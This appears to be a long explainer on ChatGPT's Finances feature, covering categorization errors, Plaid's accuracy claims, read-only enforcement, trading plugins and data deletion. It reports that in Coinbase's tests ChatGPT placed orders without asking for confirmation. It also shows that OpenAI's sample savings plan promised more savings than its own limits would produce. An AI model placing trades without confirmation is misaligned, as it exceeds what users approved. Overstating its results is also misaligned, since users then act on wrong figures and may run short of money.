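Any system that categorizes bank transactions can miscategorize purchases from stores like Target, because a transaction normally records the total and not the items. If Ruth spends $120 there, $70 on food and $50 on a sweater, the system will probably put the whole $120 in one category, making her grocery total either $50 too high or $70 too low.

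The dashboard uses the same records. For example, it compares this month's spending with recent trends, so a miscategorized transaction can make a normal month look unusual. Missing accounts also affect the dashboard. If Ruth has $2,000 in checking and owes $900 on the credit card she left out, the net worth widget would count $2,000 from these accounts instead of $1,100.

### Plaid's claim about income

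*Building a transaction foundation model to power intelligent finance* (Chetlapalli and Yao, 2026) explains how Plaid trained the model behind its claim to classify income 48% more accurately. The model is trained on pairs of transactions that mean the same thing and pairs that look alike but mean different things. A payment to Delta Air Lines and one to the insurer Delta Dental would be an example of the second kind. The model learns to represent each transaction as a point in a mathematical space, where transactions with similar meanings are close together. Plaid can then build tools on the model that name the merchant or pick a category.

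The 48% figure is hard to interpret because Plaid does not give the starting point, the measure or the test data. It could mean two very different things:

- If the share of correct answers rose by 48%, the old system was right at most about two thirds of the time. Any higher, and the new one would be above 100%.
- If the number of errors fell by 48%, a system that was right 90% of the time would now be right about 95% of the time.

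*Meet the new engine behind Plaid Income* (Shin and Manning, 2026) uses the same figure for a product that helps lenders and others verify income. It also says the new model has 84% precision for earned income, meaning 84 of every 100 deposits the model labels as earnings are in fact earnings. Three weeks later, *Everything we announced at Plaid Effects 2026* (Perret, 2026) put the precision at 86%. Both posts say the gain in precision did not reduce recall, the share of real earnings the model finds, but neither gives a recall figure.

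Income is also the category where Plaid reports the largest gain. Chetlapalli and Yao report improvements of 22% for bank fees and 14% for loan payments. Perret reports a 13% improvement across categories overall, which is probably a better guide to what a ChatGPT user would notice in a spending breakdown.

Even that may not fully carry over to Finances. Suddu Seshadri of Plaid told Tearsheet that each Plaid product combines the shared model with its own data, labels and thresholds. OpenAI then does its own categorizing. Neither company has published a test of how often Finances categorizes transactions correctly.

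### How $2,400 of spending becomes $3,700

OpenAI says transfers, credit card payments, reimbursements and duplicate pending transactions can inflate a spending breakdown. Transfers and credit card payments can cause large errors.

Suppose for a moment that Ruth had linked her card and a savings account as well as her checking account. In November, she does the following:

- buys $900 of food, clothes and gas with the card
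- pays $1,500 in rent from checking
- pays the $900 card bill from checking
- moves $400 from checking to savings

She has spent $2,400 on purchases and rent. But if ChatGPT adds up everything that left an account, it gets $3,700. The extra $1,300 is the card purchases, counted again when she paid the bill, plus the $400 she still has.

With all three accounts linked, ChatGPT has the data to avoid this. The $900 that leaves checking shows up as a payment on the card, and the $400 shows up as a deposit in savings. ChatGPT should leave out both transfers when it adds up her spending.

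Ruth did not link her card, so ChatGPT can see the payment from her checking account to the card company but not the $900 of purchases. The total depends on how ChatGPT treats that payment.

| What ChatGPT counts as spending | Total | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rent only | $1,500 | It misses all $900 of card purchases |
| Rent and the card payment | $2,400 | The total is right, but $900 has no useful category |
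| Everything that left checking | $2,800 | It includes the $400 she saved |

Ignoring card payments works when the card is linked, but now it gives a total that is $900 too low. Counting the payment works better, but only because Ruth's payment equaled her card purchases that month. If she had paid $200 of the $900, ChatGPT would have counted $1,700 and missed the other $700. And if she buys all her food with the card, ChatGPT could tell her that she spent nothing on groceries.

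Leaving out the card therefore protects some of Ruth's privacy but makes it much harder for ChatGPT to answer questions about her spending. She can reduce the problem by telling ChatGPT about the unlinked card and giving it rough totals for food, clothes and gas.

The other two causes usually involve smaller sums. If Ruth pays $120 for a group dinner and her friends send her $80, the dinner costs her $40. A restaurant may post a pending charge of $60, then a final charge of $72 that includes the tip. If the pending charge stays in the records, the meal appears to cost $132.

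### How ChatGPT uses financial memories

ChatGPT can look up the linked data and any relevant financial memories before it answers a question about the user's money. OpenAI has not explained how ChatGPT selects the transactions, or whether the language model adds them up itself or uses a calculator or other program. The best way for users to find a missing or repeated transaction is to ask ChatGPT which ones it included.

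Financial memories supply facts that a bank doesn't have. One of OpenAI's examples is "My rent is split with my partner." Suppose Ruth pays the full $1,500 rent and her partner sends her $750. Without the memory, ChatGPT could count $1,500 as her housing cost and mistake the $750 for income. The memory allows it to count only $750 for rent, which lowers her November spending from $2,400 to $1,650.

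ChatGPT can remember corrections as well as the facts and goals that users mention. If Ruth tells it that a regular payment to her sister is for childcare, ChatGPT can use that to answer later questions. Financial memories are separate from ChatGPT's other memories. In a temporary chat, ChatGPT neither uses nor creates memories.

If Ruth's partner moved out, ChatGPT could keep counting only half the rent as hers until she corrected the memory. Users can read and delete their financial memories on the Finances page, so it makes sense to check them after a change in rent, job or debts.

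### Checking OpenAI's sample savings plan

The dining estimate in OpenAI's launch demonstration is not the only one that is too high. The same problem affects most of the plan.

The sample user's spending covers February 1 to May 9, which is 98 days, or about 3.2 months. Dividing each total by that period gives a monthly average. The table compares the average with the limit ChatGPT proposed.

| Category | Total over 98 days | Monthly average | Proposed limit | Saving compared with the average | Saving in ChatGPT's plan |
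|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining | $1,620 | $503 | $450 a month | $53 | $200 |
| Shopping | $1,250 | $388 | $300 a month | $88 | $200 |
| Transportation | $1,450 | $450 | $400 a month | $50 | $150 |
| Groceries | $2,150 | $668 | $125 to $150 a week | $16 to $124 | $125 |
| Subscriptions | $420 | $130 | Cancel one or two | $30, as ChatGPT estimates | $30 |
| Total | $6,890 | $2,140 | | About $235 to $345 | $705 |

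ChatGPT added its five savings estimates correctly, but four are larger than its own spending limits would normally produce. It told the user to expect to save $150 to $250 a month on dining, but its dining limit is only about $50 below the user's average spending. The grocery estimate is just above the most that the weekly target would save. Together, the limits would save a third to half of the $705 it promised.

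Even if the user had spent nothing in the first nine days of May, so that the whole amount belonged to three months, the limits would save about $385 to $495, which would not close the gap.

The plan could still be right if the user's spending had recently risen. Limits of $450 on dining and $300 on shopping would each save $200 a month if the user would otherwise spend $650 and $500. ChatGPT mentions that shopping can "quietly turn into $500–$700 months," but it gives no monthly figures, so the user cannot tell whether their spending has risen.

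The error matters because ChatGPT then recommends an automatic transfer of $500 a month to savings before anything else. If the limits free up only $235 to $345, the remaining $155 to $265 has to come from other money. Someone with money left over each month could cover the difference, but others could run short before payday.

A user can catch this kind of mistake by asking ChatGPT for average monthly spending in each category and subtracting the proposed limit. OpenAI chose this example to present the feature, but one demonstration cannot show how often such errors occur.

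### The May benchmark and the models since

OpenAI tested its models on difficult personal finance tasks before the launch. GPT-5.5 Thinking, then the default model for conversations with linked accounts, scored 79 out of 100. GPT-5.5 Pro, available to Pro subscribers, scored 82.5. An older and faster model, GPT-5.3 Instant, scored 59.4, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now wants access to your bank account*.

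More than 50 finance professionals helped evaluate the answers, using criteria that OpenAI developed with experts. The score combines response quality and accuracy, but OpenAI's announcement does not give the weights or the separate scores. A score of 79 does not mean that 79% of the answers were correct, because if the two parts counted equally, a model could get 79 with 95 for quality and 63 for accuracy. The sample savings plan is well organized and easy to follow, so it might do well on quality despite its arithmetic.

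The benchmark also provides little information about the earlier stages. OpenAI does not report how often Finances misses a transaction, miscounts a card payment or puts a purchase in the wrong category. It did not publish the tasks or compare the models with human advisers.

In October, OpenAI moved ordinary chats to GPT-6, which the May scores do not cover. Plus and Pro users got GPT-6 Sol, Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna, and Pro subscribers who choose the "Pro" reasoning option get GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's current help page does not name a model for Finances, but if the feature follows the same defaults, a question about Ruth's spending now goes to GPT-6 or something newer.

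OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 models gave fewer answers with at least one factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant in an internal test in August on financial, medical and legal questions. Such answers were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). If GPT-5.5 Instant had made an error in 10% of its answers, Luna would have made one in about 4%. But the comparison was with GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast model, and not with GPT-5.5 Thinking, and the reported result does not separate financial questions from the rest.

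A University of Georgia study of chatbots in general found that their financial advice is inconsistent, according to Peat's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (2026). Linking an account gives ChatGPT better facts about the user, but the same facts can still lead to two different reasonable plans.

### One reviewer's test

In July, Eric Hal Schwartz tried Finances for TechRadar, using his own accounts. He first asked how much he had spent on eating out that year. ChatGPT broke the spending down by restaurant and pointed out a recent rise, which he attributed to warmer weather. He also recognized that several spikes came from birthdays and family celebrations.

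He found the answer about subscriptions one of the most practical. ChatGPT listed his streaming, software and other monthly charges together, so he didn't have to search through statements.

His third question was what had changed in his spending that month. ChatGPT picked out a few large purchases at places where he had not shopped before and asked about them. He explained that they were gifts, which the bank's records could not show. ChatGPT then treated them as one-time spending and concluded that his everyday spending had stayed fairly steady.

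Schwartz found the feature useful and easier to approach than most budgeting software. But he does not say whether he checked any of the totals against his statements, or how far back the data went. If ChatGPT had only 90 days of history, its answer about eating out "this year" would have left out spending before April.

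## What read-only access rules out and what enforces it

ChatGPT can remind Ruth that her rent is due on Friday, but it cannot pay the rent. OpenAI has published a clear list of actions that Finances does not allow, but much less about what would stop ChatGPT from taking them.

### The actions Finances cannot take

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT cannot do any of the following through Finances:

- move money
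- pay bills
- make trades
- change account settings
- change retirement contributions
- open or close financial accounts
- file taxes
- act as a financial, legal, tax or investment adviser

The item about advisers describes OpenAI's legal position, while the others describe practical limits. ChatGPT can still tell Ruth which debt to pay off first.

Users have to carry out ChatGPT's suggestions themselves. In OpenAI's sample savings plan, ChatGPT recommends an automatic transfer of $500 a month, but the user would have to set it up at the bank. ChatGPT can correct its own records, for example by moving a purchase from shopping to groceries, but this doesn't change the bank's record. It can explain an Experian credit report but cannot correct it. Checking a credit score through Finances does not affect the score.

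In its launch announcement, OpenAI says ChatGPT cannot "make any changes to your accounts." The announcement does not use the term "read-only," which comes from press coverage. The Miami Herald's *ChatGPT adds financial tools to help you integrate accounts* reports that OpenAI product lead Ty Geri told Bloomberg the access was read-only. Quartz attributes the same description to the company.

The two descriptions differ slightly. If OpenAI had permission to move Ruth's money but had never built a way for ChatGPT to do it, ChatGPT couldn't change her accounts, but OpenAI's access would not be read-only. To tell which description is accurate, Ruth would need to know where the limit is enforced.

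### Three layers of enforcement

The Plaid products OpenAI requests, the permissions Ruth grants at her bank, and the tools OpenAI gives the model can each limit what ChatGPT can do with a bank account.

| Layer | Who controls it | What it can block | What is public about Finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid products | OpenAI requests them, the user agrees and Plaid enforces the agreement | Access to account numbers or payment services | The types of data, but not the products |
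| Bank permissions | The bank and its customer | Access the customer has not authorized | The options vary by bank |
| The model's tools | OpenAI | Any action for which ChatGPT has no tool | The list of barred actions, but not the tools |

**Plaid products.** A Plaid connection is not inherently read-only. Plaid's Auth product supplies the account and routing numbers an app needs to set up a bank payment, and its Transfer product lets an app move money through Plaid. Most of the examples in Plaid's sample code for requesting a link token ask for Transactions, but one asks for Auth instead. The request for a budgeting link can therefore differ by a single entry from the request for a link that supports payments.

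OpenAI has not said which Plaid products it requests, and Robinson does not name them in his post for Plaid. An app does not need Auth or Transfer to get the four kinds of data that Finances uses, and OpenAI says ChatGPT cannot see full account numbers. OpenAI therefore probably requests neither product. However, its statement covers only what ChatGPT can see, so OpenAI's servers could in theory receive the numbers and withhold them from the model.

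When Ruth links her account, she can check whether Plaid's consent notice lists account and routing numbers and whether Chase's screen has the "always" option. Either would suggest that OpenAI can use Auth, though it may not be using it.

**Bank permissions.** With OAuth, the bank can limit what Plaid may read, and the customer may have to agree separately to share account numbers. Plaid's test bank login has a checkbox for this. If OpenAI asked for those numbers through Auth, Ruth might be able to refuse at the bank, but OpenAI could then reject the connection.

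This layer is weaker at banks without OAuth, where the customer must trust Plaid to use the password only for the agreed data. OpenAI does not receive the password in the standard process, so it cannot use the password to get around Plaid's limits.

ChatGPT can act on an account only through the tools OpenAI gives it, which are defined operations such as "get transactions" or "place order." If it has a tool for reading balances but none for sending money, it cannot make a transfer, however a user words the request. It could still wrongly tell the user that it had made one.

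OpenAI has not published the list of tools for Finances, but its *Plugin guidelines* for outside developers require a separate tool for each operation and a label showing whether the tool only reads data. A tool that looks up a share price gets the read-only label, while a tool that sells shares must instead be labeled as potentially destructive, because the user may be unable to reverse the sale.

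The labels help ChatGPT apply safeguards, but OpenAI warns that they "do not grant permission" or replace the service's own checks. A tool that sells shares could still sell them if a developer labeled it read-only by mistake.

The safest design uses several layers of protection. If OpenAI had no access to a Plaid payment product, ChatGPT could not pay anyone through Plaid even if a software error gave it a payment tool. Withholding only the payment tool is less safe. If OpenAI had Ruth's account number, ChatGPT could not use it without a payment tool, but a thief who broke into OpenAI's servers might.

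### Full and substitute account numbers

Ruth's account and routing numbers identify her checking account on ACH, the network that carries many electronic payments between U.S. banks. A company with both numbers can withdraw money from her account through ACH, as a utility does when she sets up automatic payments. The company is supposed to have her permission, but having the numbers does not prove that it does.

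This is why read-only access can still be risky if it includes account numbers. Auth only reads data, but someone can use that data to take money, which they can't do with a list of Ruth's grocery purchases. A person quoted by American Banker similarly distinguishes balances and transactions from passwords and account numbers. He says the integration may not create new security risks for financial institutions if it works like any other Plaid connection, but he is still concerned about how the AI model uses and keeps the data.

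OpenAI's promise about account numbers applies to linked accounts. If Ruth uploads a bank statement or a photo of a check, ChatGPT may be able to read the full account number on it. She can avoid this by covering the number before uploading.

Chase, PNC and U.S. Bank protect a customer's real account and routing numbers even when an app uses Auth or Transfer. They give the app substitutes that Plaid calls tokenized numbers, which work for ACH payments.

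Suppose Ruth links her Chase account to a rent payment app that uses Auth. The app can collect her rent with the substitute numbers, and a thief who steals them from the app does not learn the numbers on her checks. But the connection is not read-only, because the substitutes still work for payments.

PNC's substitute numbers also do not currently expire, even when an app's access to data does. A payment app may therefore still be able to collect money after a PNC customer lets its consent lapse.

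If OpenAI uses neither Auth nor Transfer, it would have no reason to receive either kind of number for Finances.

### Plugins that can place trades

The limits on Finances do not apply to plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other companies' services. Some plugins let users trade without leaving the conversation. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* separates the process into four stages:

1. **Installation:** The user adds the plugin to ChatGPT. This does not authorize any trades.
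2. **Authorization:** The user signs in to the provider, such as a brokerage, and reviews the permissions the plugin is requesting.
3. **Confirmation:** The user approves each transaction on a screen the provider controls.
4. **Execution:** The provider carries out the transaction and reports the result. The user should check the provider's receipt, because a message from ChatGPT does not prove that the trade went through.

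Users must be at least 18 and have both a ChatGPT account registered in the United States and an eligible account with the provider. Some plans and platforms don't support these transactions.

ChatGPT also has its own permission settings for plugins, ranging from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions," which is available for some apps. These settings determine when ChatGPT asks before using access the plugin already has. OpenAI says each trade still requires confirmation, even with a saved setting.

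Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has the best-documented trading plugin. It announced the plugin on November 17, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Fees and Order Controls for ChatGPT Trading Plugin* (2026). Depending on eligibility, customers can trade cryptocurrency, U.S. stocks and some futures, which are contracts to trade at a set price on a later date. Coinbase shows a confirmation card before a customer places, changes or cancels an order, or converts between dollars and USDC, a digital currency designed to be worth one dollar. Requests that only read data do not trigger a card.

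Other companies offer trading or purchases through ChatGPT with different forms of approval:

- **Liquid:** Its Co-Invest app, released in May, covers more than 500 markets, including stocks, cryptocurrency and foreign exchange. Users confirm each order with a tap, according to PYMNTS's *Investors Can Now Trade Directly Inside AI Chatbots*.
- **Alpaca:** The brokerage's Alpaca Live plugin can place stock orders. A sample prompt on OpenAI's page for the plugin tells ChatGPT to repeat the order and ask for confirmation. The prompt does not show whether Alpaca would require confirmation if the user left out that instruction.
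- **MoonPay:** Users can start a cryptocurrency purchase in ChatGPT but complete it outside the chat, according to Finance Magnates.

A version of OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* from before the Coinbase launch prohibits plugins from transferring money or executing investment trades. Coinbase must have received an exception, or OpenAI must have changed the rule.

### When a trade needs no confirmation

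Coinbase also offers a custom connection for AI agents, separate from its official plugin. The custom connection can place trades without the customer approving each order. Customers need it for certain services that the plugin does not support, such as some international derivatives.

Coinbase tested how chatbots place orders through its agent service. On the web, ChatGPT placed an order as soon as it got a clear instruction, while Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, first showed a preview and asked for confirmation. Less capable models sometimes chose the wrong product, such as a trade in dollars instead of USDC. The tests included GPT-5.5 Pro, so they may not reflect how newer models behave.

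These results suggest that users should not count on ChatGPT to ask before it trades. The official plugin is safer because Coinbase itself requires confirmation.

Coinbase enforces several other controls on its own servers, where neither the user's prompt nor the chatbot can change them. It checks each request against the permissions the customer granted, so reading a balance requires read access and placing an order requires write access. No tool in the service can withdraw cash or cryptocurrency from Coinbase, although the custom connection can pay approved data providers up to 5 USDC at a time.

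Customers can also cap the value of a single order and of all orders over 24 hours. These caps apply to the official plugin too, but Coinbase does not limit the size of an order unless the customer sets a cap. A purchase can still cost somewhat more than the cap, because Coinbase estimates the order's value beforehand and leaves out fees.

Robinhood limits the possible damage in another way, by giving AI agents separate accounts. It announced the accounts in May, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). An agent can trade only with the money the customer deposits there, not with the rest of the customer's Robinhood balance. Coinbase recommends a similar separation, but its isolated portfolios support only direct cryptocurrency trades, not stocks.

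### When Ruth asks ChatGPT to sell ten shares

Suppose Ruth owns 25 shares of a company at Fidelity and 15 at Coinbase, and each share is worth $200. She has linked her Fidelity account to Finances and uses the official plugin for Coinbase. She tells ChatGPT, "Sell ten of my shares."

ChatGPT can see the 25 Fidelity shares through Finances but cannot sell them. It can prepare an order only for the shares at Coinbase. To sell the Fidelity shares, Ruth has to place the order with Fidelity herself.

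The difference could affect her taxes. If she paid $150 a share at Fidelity and $90 at Coinbase, selling ten shares would produce a gain of $500 at Fidelity but $1,100 at Coinbase. Ideally, ChatGPT would point out that she owns the shares in two places and ask which ones she means.

If she chooses Coinbase, the sale should work like this:

1. ChatGPT prepares an order to sell ten shares. Depending on her settings, it may first ask for permission to use the plugin.
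2. Coinbase checks that Ruth gave the plugin write access and that the order is within any limits she set. If she capped each order at $1,500, Coinbase refuses this one, which is worth about $2,000.
3. If the order passes, Coinbase shows a confirmation card. Ruth should check the company, the number of shares and the account before she approves it.
4. Coinbase tries to sell the shares. Ruth checks the result in her Coinbase account.

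The price may differ from the one ChatGPT quoted. Coinbase warns that the stock prices its tools provide are only for reference. By default, stock orders trade during regular market hours, so if Ruth asks to sell her shares on a Saturday, the sale would not normally happen that day.

After the sale, Ruth has five shares at Coinbase. Finances still shows 25 at Fidelity, which is correct because she sold nothing there.

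With the custom connection, the same request could trigger a sale of the ten Coinbase shares without a confirmation card. If Ruth had meant the Fidelity shares, she might discover the mistake only after the sale. Naming the account in her first message would reduce that risk.

Using both services in one conversation can also spread Ruth's data further. OpenAI says a plugin may receive relevant details from the conversation or from ChatGPT's memory. If Ruth has just discussed her Fidelity holdings, some of that information could reach Coinbase with her request. OpenAI tells developers in its plugin rules to ask only for the information they need. Ruth can also limit what the plugin could receive by starting a new conversation for the trade and turning off memory.

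### From answers to action

In the May announcement, OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to go beyond answering questions about money and help users act, working with partners such as Intuit on the planned credit card and tax features.

Neither feature would require OpenAI to change its Plaid connection. Finances could supply Ruth's income and debts, and Intuit could handle a card application through a separate connection. Her checking account would stay read-only, but she could still get a new card and take on more debt.

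OpenAI has already used this approach for shopping. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a service on November 13, initially for Pro subscribers in the United States, that lets OpenAI's personal AI agents, called Dots, pay for purchases. The agent gets a payment token instead of the real card number, much as a payment app gets substitute account numbers from Chase.

With ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the items and total, selects a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

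Wallet does not depend on the accounts linked to Finances. If Ruth had a Pro subscription, she could add her Chase credit card to Wallet and still keep it out of Finances. An agent could then pay with a card whose transactions ChatGPT cannot see through Plaid. Disconnecting her checking account from Finances would not remove the card from Wallet.

Letting ChatGPT take more actions would also make its mistakes more harmful. For example, OpenAI's sample savings plan includes a $500 transfer, which is more than the plan's spending limits would free up. At present, the user has to set up the transfer through the bank and may notice the problem while doing so. If ChatGPT could set it up after one tap, the user would have less time to check the numbers. A confirmation screen could show the right amount and destination without showing that the user cannot afford the transfer.

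For Finances itself to make payments from a linked account, OpenAI would have to give ChatGPT a payment tool and a way to send the money, such as Plaid's Transfer. It would also need the user's permission, which would probably mean going through Link again. If Ruth saw a new request for account and routing numbers, she would therefore have reason to check what had changed before selecting "Continue."

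## How to disconnect an account and what gets deleted

On November 14, Ruth uses her Chase debit card to pay $64 for her sister's birthday dinner. A few days later, she asks ChatGPT how much she has spent on restaurants, and the answer includes the dinner. She explains that it was a one-time treat, and ChatGPT saves a financial memory about it.

Chase and Plaid now each have one record of the dinner, and OpenAI has three. If Ruth disconnects Chase from ChatGPT, that deletes only Plaid's copy and OpenAI's synced data.

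| Where the charge is | What removes it | Stated time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chase's records | Nothing in ChatGPT or Plaid | None |
| Plaid's copy | Disconnecting in ChatGPT, or deleting the account in Plaid Portal | 30 days after disconnecting in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI; none given for Plaid Portal |
| OpenAI's synced data | Disconnecting Finances or removing the account | 30 days |
| The conversation | Deleting the chat | Gone from view at once, permanent deletion within 30 days |
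| The financial memory | Deleting it on the Finances page or in Settings | None given |

### Disconnecting in ChatGPT

Ruth can disconnect Finances under Apps in ChatGPT's settings or from the Finances page. She can use the Accounts tab on that page to remove one account and keep the rest. OpenAI says that after either step, "synced account data is deleted from OpenAI's systems within 30 days." It says Plaid will also delete the data associated with the ChatGPT connection within 30 days, "in accordance with Plaid's policies." If Ruth disconnects on December 5, both companies have until January 4 to delete the data.

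In its May announcement, OpenAI gave a deadline only for deleting data from its own systems. The deadline for Plaid came later.

OpenAI should stop receiving new data well before the 30 days are up. In Plaid's standard process, OpenAI asks Plaid to remove the Item, and the access token for Ruth's login stops working. OpenAI also has a financial reason to make that request, because Plaid charges apps a subscription fee for Transactions, Investments and Liabilities until the app removes the Item or the user revokes permission.

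When a user removes only one of several accounts under the same login, OpenAI promises to delete that account's synced data, but it has not explained how it stops Plaid from collecting more. An Item covers the whole login, so if Ruth had linked a savings account along with her checking account, OpenAI could not remove the Item without cutting off both.

If Ruth's consent at Chase expires, new transactions stop arriving, but OpenAI's promise to delete data within 30 days applies only if she disconnects Finances or removes the account. A user who ignores an "action required" notice could therefore leave months of old transactions at OpenAI.

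Credit reports and tax documents have their own controls. Disconnecting Experian starts a separate 30-day limit for deleting the credit report data. Users delete Tax Checkup documents one by one on the Finances page, but ChatGPT keeps the tax estimate.

### What Plaid may keep

Plaid's own terms are looser than OpenAI's summary suggests. According to Plaid's *End User Privacy Policy* (2025), the company designed its systems to delete personal data automatically when an app removes a connection, but the policy does not give a number of days. Plaid may also keep data if:

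- the person still has an active connection to another app through Plaid
- Plaid needs the data for one of its own services that the person requested
- the law requires Plaid to keep it
- Plaid needs it to prevent fraud, protect privacy, provide support or investigate misuse
- Plaid has aggregated or de-identified it so that no one could reasonably trace it back to the person
- the person specifically agreed to let Plaid keep it longer

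The exception for other apps probably affects many ChatGPT users, because many people have used Plaid before. If Ruth has also linked her checking account to a budgeting app, Plaid may still need its record of the $64 dinner charge for that app. OpenAI's promise covers only data associated with the ChatGPT connection, so Plaid could delete that data within 30 days and still have a record of the charge.

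Deletion does not have to include de-identified data either. Plaid trains its transaction model on such data, so a record of the dinner could remain in the training data as a restaurant payment with no name attached.

### Deleting the conversation

The chat in which ChatGPT listed the dinner stays in Ruth's history until she deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. Nobody, including OpenAI's support staff, can restore it. If Ruth disconnects Chase on December 5 and deletes the chat on December 20, OpenAI may keep the chat until January 19, about two weeks longer than the synced data.

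OpenAI may keep a chat past the 30-day limit if it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the user's account, or if it must keep the chat to meet security or legal obligations. It does not give a maximum period for either exception.

The conversation may also contain more bank data than Ruth can see. According to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat also removes "any synced app data retained within that conversation." Its examples are Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar, but Finances is in the same Apps settings, so the rule probably covers it too. If ChatGPT looked up 40 restaurant charges to give Ruth one total, the conversation might retain some or all of them. OpenAI has not said how much financial data it keeps this way.

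Archiving a chat only hides it. The conversation and any app data in it stay in the account.

Ruth can delete chats one at a time or all at once, but OpenAI does not describe a way to delete only those that used Finances. Someone who has asked about money for months would have to find those chats among all the others. Searching for the restaurant's name might turn up the answer that listed the dinner, but not one that included it only in a monthly total.

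Uploaded files can contain another copy of the financial data. If Ruth uploaded her November bank statement and ChatGPT saved it to her Library, deleting the chat would not delete the statement. A file she added to a project stays until she deletes the file or the project.

### Deleting the memory

Ruth can delete the financial memory from the menu on the Finances page or in Settings. ChatGPT should then stop using it, but the conversation where she explained the dinner will remain. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete an ordinary saved memory that came from it, so users who want to remove a fact have to delete both the chat and the memory.

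OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. It describes financial memories as a separate type and has not said whether the same limit applies to them.

The dinner could also end up in ChatGPT's ordinary memory, which can draw on past chats. Ruth can check by asking ChatGPT what it remembers about her or by looking at the memory summary in Settings, which may be incomplete. If the dinner is there, she should delete it instead of selecting "Don't mention this again," which makes ChatGPT less likely to bring it up but leaves the original source in place.

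### What a temporary chat avoids

Ruth could have asked about her restaurant budget in a temporary chat without adding to her history or creating a memory. But ChatGPT cannot read linked accounts in temporary chats, so she would have had to type in the $64 herself. For safety reasons, OpenAI may hold on to a copy of such a chat for as long as 30 days. If a user saves a temporary chat, it becomes a regular one and stays until they delete it.

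OpenAI's help pages conflict on whether temporary chats can use existing memories. In its instructions for Finances, OpenAI says they cannot. But according to *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users can choose between "Personalized," which allows existing memories, custom instructions and plugins, and "Unpersonalized," which allows none of them. Financial memories may stay out of both modes. Ruth can avoid the uncertainty by selecting "Unpersonalized" before her first message, because she cannot change the setting afterward.

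Starting a temporary chat does not delete anything that OpenAI already has.

### Plaid Portal

Users can also disconnect ChatGPT through Plaid or their bank. Both methods stop new data from syncing, but OpenAI's promise to delete data it has already synced doesn't cover them.

| Route | New data for ChatGPT | OpenAI's synced data | Plaid's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect in ChatGPT | Stops | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days | Plaid deletes it within 30 days, with exceptions |
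| "Disconnect app" in Plaid Portal | Stops | May remain | Needs a separate step |
| "Delete from Plaid" in Plaid Portal | Stops, as it does for other connected apps | May remain | Plaid deletes it, with exceptions |
| Revoke access at the bank | Stops, though Plaid may take 24 to 48 hours to register the change | May remain | May remain |

Plaid Portal is a website where people in the United States can see which accounts they have connected to which apps, and what types of data each app receives. To sign up, Ruth has to verify her phone number and email address and create a password.

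The user can then select ChatGPT, choose "Disconnect app" and confirm the bank. Plaid warns in *How do I disconnect my financial accounts from an app* that this stops only future sharing, and that users must contact the app to delete data it has already collected.

Ruth would have to delete Plaid's copy separately. She would open the list of accounts, select Chase, choose "Delete from Plaid" and type "delete" to confirm. Plaid would then stop sending new data from that account to any connected app, so her budgeting app would lose access too. Deleting the copy would not cancel any payment authorization she has given another company.

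Plaid Portal may not show every connection, particularly if the user chose one of Plaid's faster ways to connect. If a connection is missing, Plaid asks people to use its Privacy Request Form, which requires information to confirm their identity. After deleting someone's data, Plaid may still keep minimal information for security and compliance.

For most people who want to leave Finances, disconnecting in ChatGPT is the better choice because it covers both OpenAI and Plaid. Plaid Portal is more useful for someone who can no longer get into their ChatGPT account or who wants to check which other apps still have access.

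### Revoking access at the bank

Many banks that use OAuth let customers withdraw an app's access on the bank's own site. J.P. Morgan's Security Center has a page called "Linked apps and websites," where customers can see which apps have access and remove them at any time. Chase, which is part of the same company, has a page with the same name. Heard, another app that uses Plaid, tells Chase customers to look there for the app's name followed by "via Plaid."

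If Ruth revokes access at Chase, Plaid takes about 24 to 48 hours to mark the connection as needing a new login. Chase may stop supplying data sooner.

When a user revokes access through Plaid Portal, Plaid notifies the app, but some banks' systems do not trigger that notice. Without it, OpenAI may not know why the connection stopped, and might treat it as broken and ask Ruth to repair it.

If a customer stops sharing just one account, Plaid treats that account as closed. Plaid stops returning its data but usually does not notify the app. PNC is currently the only bank for which Plaid sends a specific notice.

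Plaid advises apps to delete a user's data after the user revokes access. It cites a federal rule, but it is not currently enforcing that rule's requirements proactively. OpenAI's terms for Finances do not mention revoking access at the bank, so if Ruth wants OpenAI to delete the synced data, she should also disconnect in ChatGPT.

If she wants to share less, she also has to change her permissions at Chase, because Chase keeps the earlier ones even if she disconnects ChatGPT and links it again. For example, she would have to go to Chase to remove a credit card she had shared by mistake. Heard tells its customers to open Chase's Security Center, select "Edit sharing" and uncheck the account.

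At some banks that use OAuth, the list of connected apps may also show a connection as active after the app has removed it. If Chase still lists ChatGPT after Ruth disconnects, OpenAI can no longer get her data, because its access token has stopped working. She can remove the entry at Chase to be sure.

### When a court suspended deletion

In 2025, OpenAI's exception for legal obligations applied to most ChatGPT users. The New York Times and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI had asked the court to make it preserve users' conversations as possible evidence. OpenAI confirmed that it had been keeping deleted and temporary chats since mid-May, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. Some users were angry to learn that their deleted chats still existed.

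Lightcap (2025), writing as OpenAI's chief operating officer, states in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most business customers who used OpenAI's models through its API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers whose agreements prevented OpenAI from storing their data. The court confirmed the exemption for Enterprise at a hearing on May 27.

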